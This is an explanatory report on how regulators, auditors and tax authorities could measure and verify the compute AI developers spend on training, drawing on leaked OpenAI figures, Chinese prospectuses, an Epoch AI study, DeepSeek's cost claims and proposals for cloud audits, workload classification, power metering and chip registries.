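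In November 2025 the writer Ed Zitron published figures from leaked documents about OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, then its main cloud provider. The figures indicated that OpenAI had spent about $8.7 billion on inference in Microsoft's cloud in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $3.8 billion in all of 2024. OpenAI had also paid Microsoft $866 million in those nine months as a share of its revenue.

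OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft depend on how much OpenAI sold, not how many chips it used, so counting them as compute spending would be wrong. The $8.7 billion is for computing, but a company can record inference as cost of revenue when it serves paying customers, as marketing when it serves free users, and as research when the models generate training data. Treating all the inference as cost of revenue might therefore also be wrong.

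TechCrunch reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI had paid for inference largely in cash but for training mostly with credits from Microsoft's investment. A regulator who looked only at bank transfers would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's spending on training. This is the same problem that free credits pose in the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, at the scale of the industry's best-known developer.

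Neither leak was a full set of audited accounts, which would cover the credits better. Accountants record the value of a service when a company receives it, even if the company pays no cash, so training bought with credits would appear under research expense. Because Microsoft is a major shareholder, OpenAI would also have to disclose material transactions with it in a note. The auditor would check that the note was complete and that research expense and cost of revenue were fairly stated. But a single total for cloud services from Microsoft could still combine training with inference, and research expense could combine the compute for dozens of models with the salaries of the people who built them.

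Leaks are also weak as disclosure because nobody has to correct them and readers cannot be sure they have seen the definitions behind the numbers. For example, Zitron's revenue-share figures appear to be net of money that Microsoft owed OpenAI from selling OpenAI's models, so calculating OpenAI's revenue from them would give too low a figure.

### Tax relief for research computing

Tax authorities have reason to ask for more detail than investors do, because companies that claim research relief pay less tax. Since April 2023, Britain's research relief can cover rented cloud computing, as the American research credit does.

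A British company can claim only for the cloud costs of qualifying research, and must divide the cost on a "just and reasonable" basis if it also uses the service for something else. In the $20 million example, the hours spent serving customers would not qualify. The 8 million hours of training and experiments might qualify, at a cost of $16 million, or $17.8 million if the developer includes most of the idle time. At the main British credit rate of 20%, including that idle time would increase the credit by about $356,000 before tax.

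A company claiming British research tax relief must send the tax authority a form that states its qualifying cloud costs separately and describes its main research projects. The description must cover the advance in science or technology each project sought and the uncertainties it had to resolve. An inspector who doubts the claim can ask for supporting records, such as job logs, project plans and the calculation used to divide the cloud bill.

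For tax years beginning in 2026 or later, the Internal Revenue Service plans to require most large claimants to list their research on the US form by "business component", meaning a new or improved product, process or piece of software. They would have to list enough components to cover at least 80% of their qualifying costs, up to a maximum of 50 components, and give the cost of rented computers for each one.

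This could be the closest a routine US financial filing comes to listing a model by name. If Anthropic listed a new version of Claude as a component, tax officials would have a figure for the compute rented to develop it. But a company has some freedom in defining its components, and might group a whole family of models as a single component. The figure would also combine experiments with the final training run and exclude chips that the developer owned.

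Tax credit claims are also poorly suited to revealing hidden training to a regulator, because tax inspectors look for companies that claim too much research, and a developer that wanted to conceal a run could leave its cost out of the claim. A company with large losses would lose little by doing this, since the credit may have little immediate value to it. Even an honest claim would reach the tax authority months after the end of the year.

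### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and publicly pledged to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The sources were in a position to know, but OpenAI published no usage records that could confirm or refute their account.

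An auditor could have helped with the first half of the calculation, because "secured to date" refers to the compute that OpenAI owned or had under contract in July 2023, and auditors are good at establishing which contracts a company had signed by a given date. The auditor would still have needed to know whether OpenAI measured compute in dollars, accelerator-hours or FLOP, and whether capacity it could cancel counted as secured.

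The fixed date makes the pledge smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI had secured, for illustration, $5 billion of compute by then, it would have owed the team $1 billion over four years, or $250 million a year if spread evenly. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI was spending on research at a rate of $13.4 billion a year. In this example, it could have kept the pledge in full while spending less than 2% of its research budget on alignment.

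To find out how much compute the team received, an investigator would need job records that name the team or project behind each run, and a definition of alignment work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it safer and also makes it a better product. OpenAI's accounts would include both this training and the superalignment team's own experiments in research and development. OpenAI might have met the target easily if it had counted all of that training, but fallen far short if it had counted only the team's experiments.

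## What research spending says about a single training run

Anthropic has not published how it divides its compute between training models and serving customers. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), have published more. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and reported the cost of computing for customers separately from their research costs. They have also released most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the compute used to train each one and compare it with the accounts.

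### Research and serving in the two prospectuses

MiniMax sells chatbots, a video generator called Hailuo and a companion app, and rents all its research compute. Its draft prospectus lists "cloud services expenses related to training" under research and development, and the cost of running models for its commercial products under cost of sales. Zhipu similarly lists computing fees as a separate item within its cost of revenue.

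| Period | MiniMax: research compute | MiniMax: serving compute | Zhipu: all research costs | Zhipu: serving compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4.1 million | None | RMB 84 million | None |
| 2023 | $47.2 million | $4.1 million | RMB 529 million | RMB 12.0 million |
| 2024 | $140.6 million | $26.0 million | RMB 2,195 million | RMB 30.2 million |
| 2025 (MiniMax nine months, Zhipu six) | $142.4 million | $38.0 million | RMB 1,595 million | RMB 35.8 million |

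MiniMax's research compute figure covers training, experiments with model architectures, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes, and the company doesn't break it down by model. MiniMax also moves machines between training and inference as demand changes, so the split between the two columns depends on its own records of which job ran where, as it does at Anthropic.

Zhipu's serving costs are low partly because its customers supplied most of the machines. In 2024, 84.5% of its revenue came from models installed on customers' own hardware, and Zhipu's accounts don't include the computing those customers did. Asia Tech Review's *China's AI startups find growth but costs spiral* reports that cloud-based services grew from 15% of Zhipu's revenue to 86.5% in a year, and that its cost of revenue rose 635% in the first half of 2026. Some of that increase probably reflects Zhipu paying for chips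 that its customers used to provide, so a regulator who used cost of revenue to measure computing would overestimate how much the computing had grown.

Hong Kong requires listed companies to publish results only every six months. In the first half of 2026, research and development spending rose 139% at MiniMax and 34% at Zhipu. A large training run in January could have contributed to either increase, but investors would not have seen its cost until after June, and then only as part of a total that included six months of salaries and experiments.

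### Suppliers identified by a letter

A regulator has to know who a developer's cloud provider is to check the developer's compute bill against the provider's logs. MiniMax's prospectus lists its main suppliers only by letter. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, suppliers A, B, C, G and H are Chinese companies, I and K are based in Singapore, and J is incorporated in both countries. All the cloud suppliers on Zhipu's list are Chinese.

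Investors can tell from the letters whether MiniMax depends heavily on one supplier, but an outside regulator would have to ask MiniMax for the suppliers' names. Even then, a Chinese regulator might have trouble getting logs from Singapore, and a Singaporean regulator would see only part of the total.

The one exception to this anonymity is Alibaba, a Chinese technology group that held almost 14% of MiniMax before the listing. Hong Kong's listing rules require companies to disclose regular dealings with major shareholders, so MiniMax had to report that it bought $10.0 million of cloud services from Alibaba in 2024 and $58.3 million in the first nine months of 2025. The second amount equals about a third of MiniMax's total cloud costs for training and inference in those months.

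MiniMax also had to set annual limits on these purchases: $115 million for 2026, $125 million for 2027 and $135 million for 2028. It says it pays Alibaba's standard rates, so a regulator could convert the spending into accelerator-hours more reliably than it could for the discounted partnerships that the Federal Trade Commission studied. But MiniMax attributes the growth in its purchases to both training and inference and does not separate the two.

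### How Epoch AI estimated the cost of final runs

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models with estimates of their training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combined this database with the two prospectuses to estimate how much of each company's research compute went into the final training runs of released models.

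The analysis started with the estimated FLOP for each model, including pre-training and later tuning. If a company had released a base model and a tuned version of it, the analysis counted the base model's compute only once. It used a range where a company had published too little for a precise estimate.

They then converted FLOP into dollars by reversing the earlier conversion from accelerator-hours. They assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per accelerator-hour, and utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training. Under these assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs from about $1.2 million, at the low price and high utilisation, to about $5.6 million, at the high price and low utilisation. At $2 an hour and 23% utilisation, near the middle of both ranges, it costs about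 $2.4 million.

To allow for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Within each repetition, they applied the same price and utilisation to every model because they reasoned that these depend mostly on market conditions at the time. An error in the price therefore affects the total and doesn't average out between models.

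Companies pay for training some months before they release the model, so the study also includes a one-quarter delay. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu matched spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. For Zhipu, they matched spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released between October 2024 and September 2025.

Finally, they divided the estimated cost of the final runs by the research compute spending that each company had reported:

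| Company | Research compute spending, as given in the study | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which they estimate cost $18 million to train, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because they removed Hailuo from the cost of the final runs but could not remove the research behind it from total spending.

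The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch estimate, since OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It implies that about $500 million went into the final runs of models such as GPT-4.5, and the rest into experiments, synthetic data and other research.

Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy ideas that others have already paid to test. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. The figures are too uncertain, and three companies are too few, to settle the question.

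Training a model on the outputs of another company's model can also put part of the compute cost on that company's books. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If that is right, Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of generating those answers, while MiniMax's includes at most what it paid for access.

### Weak points in the estimate

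The study's $141 million spending figure for MiniMax covers calendar year 2024, not the stated period of October 2024 to September 2025. Based on the prospectus, spending in that period was about $180 million, which is the 2024 total minus $103.1 million for the first nine months of 2024, plus $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025.

The 22.6% share probably uses the right period. Denain and Wu say Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute. Hailuo 02's $18 million would be 44% of the final-run total if they had calculated the share from $180 million, but 56% if they had used $141 million. Zhipu's $216 million may have the same problem. It equals 71% of Zhipu's 2024 research costs, close to MiniMax's 74%, but only 53% of its costs in the period the study names.

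The choice of period affects the share because spending was growing fast. If Denain and Wu had compared the same MiniMax models with spending in calendar year 2024, the share would have been about 29%. A model that MiniMax trained in the summer of 2025 and released in 2026 would also have added to its spending without being counted among the final runs.

Zhipu's spending figure is also incomplete, because it covers fees to outside computing suppliers but not the equipment Zhipu owns or leases. Depreciation on its property and equipment was RMB 270 million in 2024, or about $38 million. If all of that were for research computing, the final-run share would fall from 12.3% to roughly 10.5%.

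Reinforcement learning is harder to price than other training because generating answers uses the chips less efficiently. The body of the study gives a utilisation range of 5% to 20% for this stage, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. The same job costs twenty times as much at 1% utilisation as at 20%, so the discrepancy could matter for models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

The shares are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle while researchers fix the problems. If a company spends 10% of its budget on final runs at 30% utilisation and the rest on experiments at 10% utilisation, the final runs account for 25% of the FLOP. A regulator whose legal threshold is set in operations therefore can't use the dollar share directly.

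None of these problems undermines the main finding. Even at 29%, final runs would be a minority of MiniMax's research spending, and the study reaches the same conclusion for three quite different companies. But a regulator can't use the method to find an unknown run, because it starts from models that the companies have already released and takes only the denominator, total research spending, from their accounts.

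Denain and Wu did not observe how the companies spent the remainder. At MiniMax it was about $139 million, which they attribute to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. At $2 an hour and 23% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, costs about $24 million, so MiniMax's remainder could have paid for five unreleased models of that size. Denain and Wu think the companies probably either released their largest models or built their private ones with a little extra training on the same base. That assumption is reasonable for companies that want customers, but a regulator looking for a concealed run could not rely on it.

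### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a cost for a single run without publishing any accounts. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, it reported that training took 2.788 million accelerator-hours on H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and later tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

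The hours fit the model's published design. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips had to run at a believable 35% or so of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek supplied both sets of numbers, though, so the match shows that its claims are consistent but doesn't independently confirm them.

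DeepSeek explicitly excluded its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data from the $5.6 million it reported for training V3. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. When DeepSeek's next model, R1, became famous in January 2025, many people took the $5.6 million as the full cost of building a leading AI model. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which covered only the extra training on top of V3.

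The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that month that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, in servers that had cost about $1.6 billion. That sum covers equipment that would last for years and serve many purposes, including the hedge fund's own work, whereas the $5.6 million is the rental value of 2,048 chips for about two months. The two figures measure different things, though some commentators treated the larger one as evidence that DeepSeek had lied about V3.

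Both figures can therefore be correct. A fleet of 50,000 chips provides 438 million accelerator-hours a year, and V3 would have used 0.6% of them. If accountants spread the $1.6 billion over five years, the annual charge would be $320 million, and V3's share would be about $2 million. The $5.6 million figure is higher because it is based on a rental price, which also has to cover electricity, staff, idle time and the owner's profit.

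An auditor with DeepSeek's fixed-asset register could have tested the $1.6 billion by checking purchase invoices and counting servers. The auditor would have needed the job logs for V3 to test the $5.6 million. Published accounts would not show a $2 million share of a $320 million depreciation charge separately.

### What an annual total can rule out

A company can't spend more on one run in a year than it spends on all its research compute. A regulator can use this limit to rule out some runs, provided its assumptions err towards overestimating their size. At $1.50 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, the $4.1 million that MiniMax spent in 2022 would buy about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the accounts were complete, MiniMax can't have trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 that year. The same assumptions give 3.9 × 10^25 for 2023, so from then on a regulator can't rule out such a model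 from the accounts alone.

For the twelve months to September 2025, the $180 million would buy at most about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on those assumptions, which is above California's threshold of 10^26. With the middle assumptions it would buy 7.4 × 10^25, which is below. The table uses the middle assumptions to show how differently MiniMax could have spent the money:

| Use of the $180 million | FLOP in the largest run | Above the EU threshold? |
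|---|---|---|
| One run with the whole budget | 7.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| One run with 22.6% of the budget, and the rest on experiments | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Ten equal runs of $18 million | 7.4 × 10^24 | No |
| 1,000 experiments of $180,000 | 7.4 × 10^22 | No |

MiniMax would report the same research compute expense in all four cases. Materiality might explain this at Anthropic but not at MiniMax, where an $18 million run would be far above any likely threshold, since one percent of 2024 revenue was about $305,000. An auditor would care whether the $18 million was real and whether it belonged under research. The published accounts would still not list it separately, because MiniMax reports research costs by type, such as cloud services and staff, not by model.

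The upper limit also fails if some of the compute is missing from the research line. A sister company might own the chips, as High-Flyer could for DeepSeek, and lend them without charge. A company that owns its hardware might record the depreciation under another heading. Government grants can also reduce the research line, because international accounting rules allow a company to subtract a grant from the expense it helps pay for. MiniMax and Zhipu have both received grants, according to ChinaTalk. If a grant covered half of a developer's $40 million compute bill, the research line might show only $20 million, and a regulator who relied on it would set the limit at half the compute the developer had used.

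## Auditing the compute that cloud providers supply

A developer's research budget sets only a loose limit on the size of its largest training run. A regulator that collected cloud providers' allocation logs could count accelerator-hours instead of estimating them from prices.

### The compute provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to do this, which they call a "compute provisioning audit". They designed it for export controls. BIS, the US export control agency, might in future let a foreign cloud provider buy American chips only if it limited how much compute it sold to customers outside the United States. BIS would then need to find out whether the provider had kept to the limit. The audit has four steps:

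1. The provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, and links them to each customer. If it measures power draw or how busy the chips are, it includes those figures.
2. It converts each customer's accelerator-hours into FLOP with the earlier formula.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to BIS or to an accredited auditor, with the billing and utilisation records behind it.

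For the earlier purchase of 10 million accelerator-hours, the provider would report about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if it assumed 35% utilisation throughout. If it had measured the chips and found them idle for 1 million of those hours, it would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Because the provider carries out all four steps itself, this is closer to disclosure than to an audit until someone outside the company tests the records. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and no system yet exists for accrediting private auditors. To keep the work manageable, Avellar and Grunewald suggest covering only customers that are in countries with a high risk of prohibited uses and that use more than a set number of accelerator-hours per quarter.

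The comparison with billed hours helps catch mistakes, such as a job assigned to the wrong customer. It is much weaker against fraud, because a dishonest provider could leave a job out of both records. It also can't catch work that the provider did for itself and never billed. Because reports come only twice a year, the regulator might not learn until July about a six-week run that a customer finished in January.

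Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as novel, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, which means it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. They rate physical inspections as more effective and a simple check of export documents as less effective. These ratings are their judgement, not the result of tests. They accept that companies could falsify most of the records, but argue that each check makes cheating more expensive and that the costs add up. This is a good argument about smugglers, who need to make a profit on each deal, but it is less reassuring about a government or a large company that wants one particular model badly enough to pay.

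### Measuring how much work the chips did

Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could improve on billed hours and an assumed utilisation by taking measurements from the machines.

Accelerators contain counters that record how many instructions the chip executes. Providers can also measure how fast data moves in and out of a chip's memory, and can draw on the power and network data they record for maintenance. None of these is a perfect measure of FLOP. For example, power draw rises when a chip starts working, but not in proportion to the number of operations. Some customers rent "bare metal" machines, on which they control all the software. The provider may be unable to read the counters on these machines, but it still controls the network and can meter the electricity.

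Even an accurate counter may not give the number that a law requires. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because this is quicker than storing the first result and fetching it again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the operations that the hardware performs from those that the model strictly needs. If the chips repeat the whole prediction step, they perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The counters would then show 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that the usual formula, based on parameters and tokens, puts at 9 × 10^24, so a regulator has to specify which figure it wants.

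### Telling training from inference

A customer's total compute use does not show what the compute was used for. Heim and colleagues think providers could often work this out without reading any code or data, a process they call workload classification.

To identify a large training run, a provider could start with the size and network of the cluster, then look at how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues expected such a run to keep its chips at a fairly constant load, to send data between them in regular patterns that reflect how the developer has divided up the job, and to exchange little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot service constantly exchanges data with its users.

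They suggest that each provider list the clusters it offers that could train a leading model, and gather examples of known jobs run on them. The provider could use these examples to set simple rules or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs into types. Customers would declare what they were running, and the provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's result and follow up on doubtful cases.

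The experimental evidence that Heim and colleagues cite is encouraging but indirect. Researchers at MIT published measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI accelerators, and classifiers trained on this data were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Other researchers have classified computing jobs from power draw alone, and there is some evidence that power use over time can help separate inference from training. But identifying a job's architecture does not establish whether a customer with 50,000 chips is training a new model or serving an old one.

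Heim and colleagues give three reasons for caution. The researchers generated most of the data by running the jobs themselves, so the software was probably more uniform than in a commercial data centre. They also used few types and sizes of cluster. Finally, a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

Reportable training runs are rare, so even a fairly accurate classifier could produce mostly false reports. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs in a year, and 10 of them are training runs that the law covers. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of the real ones and about 50 others, so roughly five out of six reports would be wrong. The provider could reduce the share of false reports by checking only the largest clusters, where a higher share of the jobs are training runs.

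A customer could also try to disguise its training by using unusual number formats, sending artificial traffic to the internet, or running its chips less efficiently. These methods all slow training, and Heim and colleagues think the added cost might deter many attempts. If a disguise added 20% to the cost of a $160 million run, the developer would pay an extra $32 million. A sensible company would not spend that much to avoid a small fine, but it might to avoid a ban on its model.

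The patterns also go out of date as training methods change. As developers use more reinforcement learning, which partly resembles inference, a classifier that worked well on 2024 training runs might miss a growing share of training compute.

Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement to other checks, because they want to verify rules about what kind of model a developer trained or deployed, and a classifier can at best separate development from deployment. That limit would matter less to a regulator that only wanted to count training FLOP against a threshold, although the regulator would still have to decide how to treat workloads whose classification is doubtful.

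### Correct and complete declarations

Baker and colleagues studied how rival countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. In their scheme, companies would confidentially declare which large clusters they owned and what they used them for. Inspectors would have to establish that these declarations were correct and complete.

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, so a developer that declares a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP must not have used 1.2 × 10^26. It is complete if it leaves out nothing large, such as a second big job on the same cluster or another cluster that the developer owns. Thorough checks on declared jobs are of little use if nobody looks for undeclared ones, because anyone who wants to cheat will choose whichever part of the scheme is easiest to get around.

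A compute audit that tested only the logs a provider chose to hand over could fail in the same way that nuclear inspections failed in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the agency later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country.

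Financial auditors make a similar distinction. To test whether an entry in the books is real, an auditor picks the entry and looks for the object or event behind it. To test whether the books are complete, the auditor picks an object and looks for its entry. In a data centre, the test for completeness would mean choosing a machine on the floor and asking for the log that shows who was using it on a given day.

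Baker and colleagues, however, treat financial audits only as a supplementary check. They consider such checks too limited or too easy to evade to settle any of the main questions. An auditor could check whether an organisation's cash flows added up, but the organisation could forge the documents. Baker and colleagues put more weight on six other sources of evidence: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

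The devices that Baker and colleagues describe need much more research, so whistleblower programmes are probably the easiest to start soon. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, not counting anyone at Microsoft, and many of them would have noticed if a declaration left out a run they had worked on. Inspectors could show employees the parts of a declaration that cover their own work and ask whether they are accurate. If many employees met the inspectors regularly, a meeting would not mark anyone out as an informer. Baker and colleagues also list finance and procurement staff among the people who might know about an undeclared cluster, since they would handle the chip orders and power bills. The chance that these staff would report it would also make it riskier for a company to forge its accounts.

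A similar study, *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* by Wasil and colleagues (2024), gives more weight to financial records as a source of leads. It examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Several of these, including financial intelligence, satellite images and energy monitoring, need little or no access from the country under suspicion, whereas inspections of data centres and developers need its consent. A large unexplained payment could therefore help identify where to request an inspection, though not what the inspectors would find.

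### A reconciliation for one cluster

To test completeness, an auditor would start from the number of chips rather than the bills. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 219 million accelerator-hours available in a quarter, which is about 2,190 hours long. The auditor subtracts the hours the provider billed to customers and the hours it logged as its own use. The last column of the table shows how much computing each line could contain, assuming the usual 10^15 FLOP/s and 35% utilisation.

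| | Accelerator-hours | Share of capacity | Possible FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 219 million | 100% | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Billed to customers | 150 million | 68.5% | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Logged as internal use | 40 million | 18.3% | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 29 million | 13.2% | 3.7 × 10^25 |

The unexplained hours equal about 13,000 chips running for the whole quarter. There could be an innocent explanation, since some chips may have been broken, kept as spares or left without a customer. If the provider was still installing machines in the first month, the true capacity was also lower than 219 million hours. The auditor would ask for repair tickets, installation dates and sales records, and would expect them to explain most of the difference.

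They would rarely account for all of it, so the auditor would have to accept some error. Even 5% of the capacity is 11 million hours, enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. It also equals 5,000 chips running for three months, which Baker and colleagues would count as large-scale use. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in this cluster, the auditor would have to account for all but 3.6% of the hours.

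Larger clusters need even tighter limits, because the same percentage error can conceal a larger model. In a cluster of a million chips, the auditor could leave only 0.36% of the hours unexplained. A 5% error would hide a run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold.

A provider's financial auditor has little reason to do this calculation. A chip that nobody rents for a week produces no invoice or revenue to check. Auditors of a fast-growing company also tend to worry that it has recorded sales that did not happen, not that it has supplied computing without charging for it.

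The explained hours are a bigger problem than the unexplained ones. The 40 million hours of internal use have no outside customer or invoice, only a label the provider chose, and could contain five training runs at the EU's threshold. The 150 million billed hours could contain almost two training runs at California's threshold, even if an accountant's report found the provider's metering controls sound.

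The FLOP figures also depend on the assumed utilisation. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. Over that range, the unexplained 29 million hours could represent from about 1.0 × 10^24 to 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that wants to rule out a large run should assume a high utilisation, though it will then investigate more companies that have done nothing wrong.

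### Checking hours against declared work

Baker and colleagues suggest a way to test the billed hours too. The auditor takes a job that the developer has declared and works out how many hours it should have needed:

hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × 3,600 × efficient utilisation)

Suppose a developer rented 60 million of the 150 million billed hours and says it used them all for one run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If an efficient developer would reach 50% utilisation on such a job, the run should have taken about 22 million hours. The developer would need to explain the other 38 million hours, which could have supplied another 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the same efficiency.

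The developer may reply that its software is inefficient and reached only 18.5%. That figure is low but possible, and the auditor can't tell from the hours alone whether the developer is hiding a second run or really does have inefficient software. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors could help developers reach the expected efficiency. A company might welcome this help, but not from inspectors who worked for a rival country.

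The calculation also assumes that the developer ran the job it declared. To check this, Baker and colleagues suggest repeating randomly chosen segments of the training on secure machines and comparing the results. A developer might still be able to fake the records of a run that never happened, so they want further tests to detect this. The inspectors would need access to the model, its code and its training data, which is far more than a cloud provider's records contain.

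### What power readings add

Electricity data can help test the provider's claim that chips were idle. If each busy accelerator and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, as assumed earlier, 29 million hours of work would use about 41 gigawatt-hours. The same number of idle hours would use about 14 gigawatt-hours if an idle chip draws a third as much power. The difference of 27 gigawatt-hours is almost 9% of what the whole cluster would use at full load, so it would show up on the electricity bill.

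Customers also leave chips idle after paying for them. If they left idle 29 million of the chip-hours they had paid for, while the provider secretly used the 29 million it claimed were idle, the electricity bill would be the same as if the provider were telling the truth. The auditor would need timestamped power readings for each rack or server to compare with the allocation log.

The provider would normally own those meters. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that both sides have examined, housed in enclosures that would reveal tampering. The most precise results might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would leave a larger margin of error.

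More precise sensors might also reveal the type of work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the measured power pattern with the one the declared job should produce. They warn that a developer might produce the expected pattern with less work and use the saved time for something else.

### Customers that use several clouds

A reconciliation covers only one provider, but a developer can split a training run between two. If the developer used 100,000 chips for 17 days at each, each provider would record about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold, even though the whole run would be just above the threshold.

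Heim and colleagues recommend that providers report speed as well as total compute. In this example, both providers could see that the customer had enough chips to reach the threshold in about five weeks, even though it left after 17 days. A regulator could then ask where the customer went next.

Heim and colleagues also argue that the largest training runs are difficult to split among providers. A developer whose model needs ten times the threshold would have to divide the work among more than ten providers, and few can supply enough chips. This argument is persuasive for a company trying to build the most powerful model in the world, but less so for a developer whose model is only slightly over the threshold, who needs just two providers.

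Avellar and Grunewald, like Egan and Heim, want providers to share information to catch such cases. The providers or regulator adding up the totals would also have to account for resellers. If one cloud company rents chips from another and then rents them to a developer, the same hours could appear in two reports, or in neither if each company expects the other to report them.

### Chips outside the books

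Every calculation so far assumes that the auditor knows how many chips there are. BIS has some relevant records, because exporters state quantities and buyers in their licence applications and shipping declarations. But these records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now. The general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory, though foreign data centres with a special approval from BIS must keep one and report twice a year.

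Even a physical count of servers can be wrong. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the indictment, the defendants had allegedly already shipped the real servers when inspectors came to check on them, and the inspectors were shown non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

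The same trick would defeat the reconciliation. If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example were fakes, the provider could log their 21.9 million hours as idle while the real chips performed up to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP somewhere else. The invoices would be genuine, the serial numbers would match, and the company's balance sheet would list equipment that it had paid for. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the identity of the people who meet them, check the labels for tampering, and test whether the machines work. Advanced AI chips also contain a secret cryptographic key, which is much harder to fake than a label, so an inspector could switch on a chip and use its key to verify its identity.

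Inspectors would need to test only a small sample of chips. If 5,000 of the 100,000 chips are missing or fake, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could avoid some visits by naming particular chips and giving the owner one or two days to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Owners already remove chips for repair. Staff at an American research centre replaced about 0.45% of one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year.

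Response times can also help to show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia is developing a version of this system. The system would work only once the owner had connected the chips to a network, and an attacker who took over one of the trusted servers could falsify the results.

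All of these tests require choosing chips from a list, so a chip that isn't listed can't be selected. Avellar and Grunewald favour a central registry of chips and their owners, as do Heim and colleagues. A registry started from the manufacturer's production records would be fairly complete for new chips, because a buyer could not keep a chip off the list by failing to report it. Chips already in use would be harder to trace, and smuggled ones harder still.

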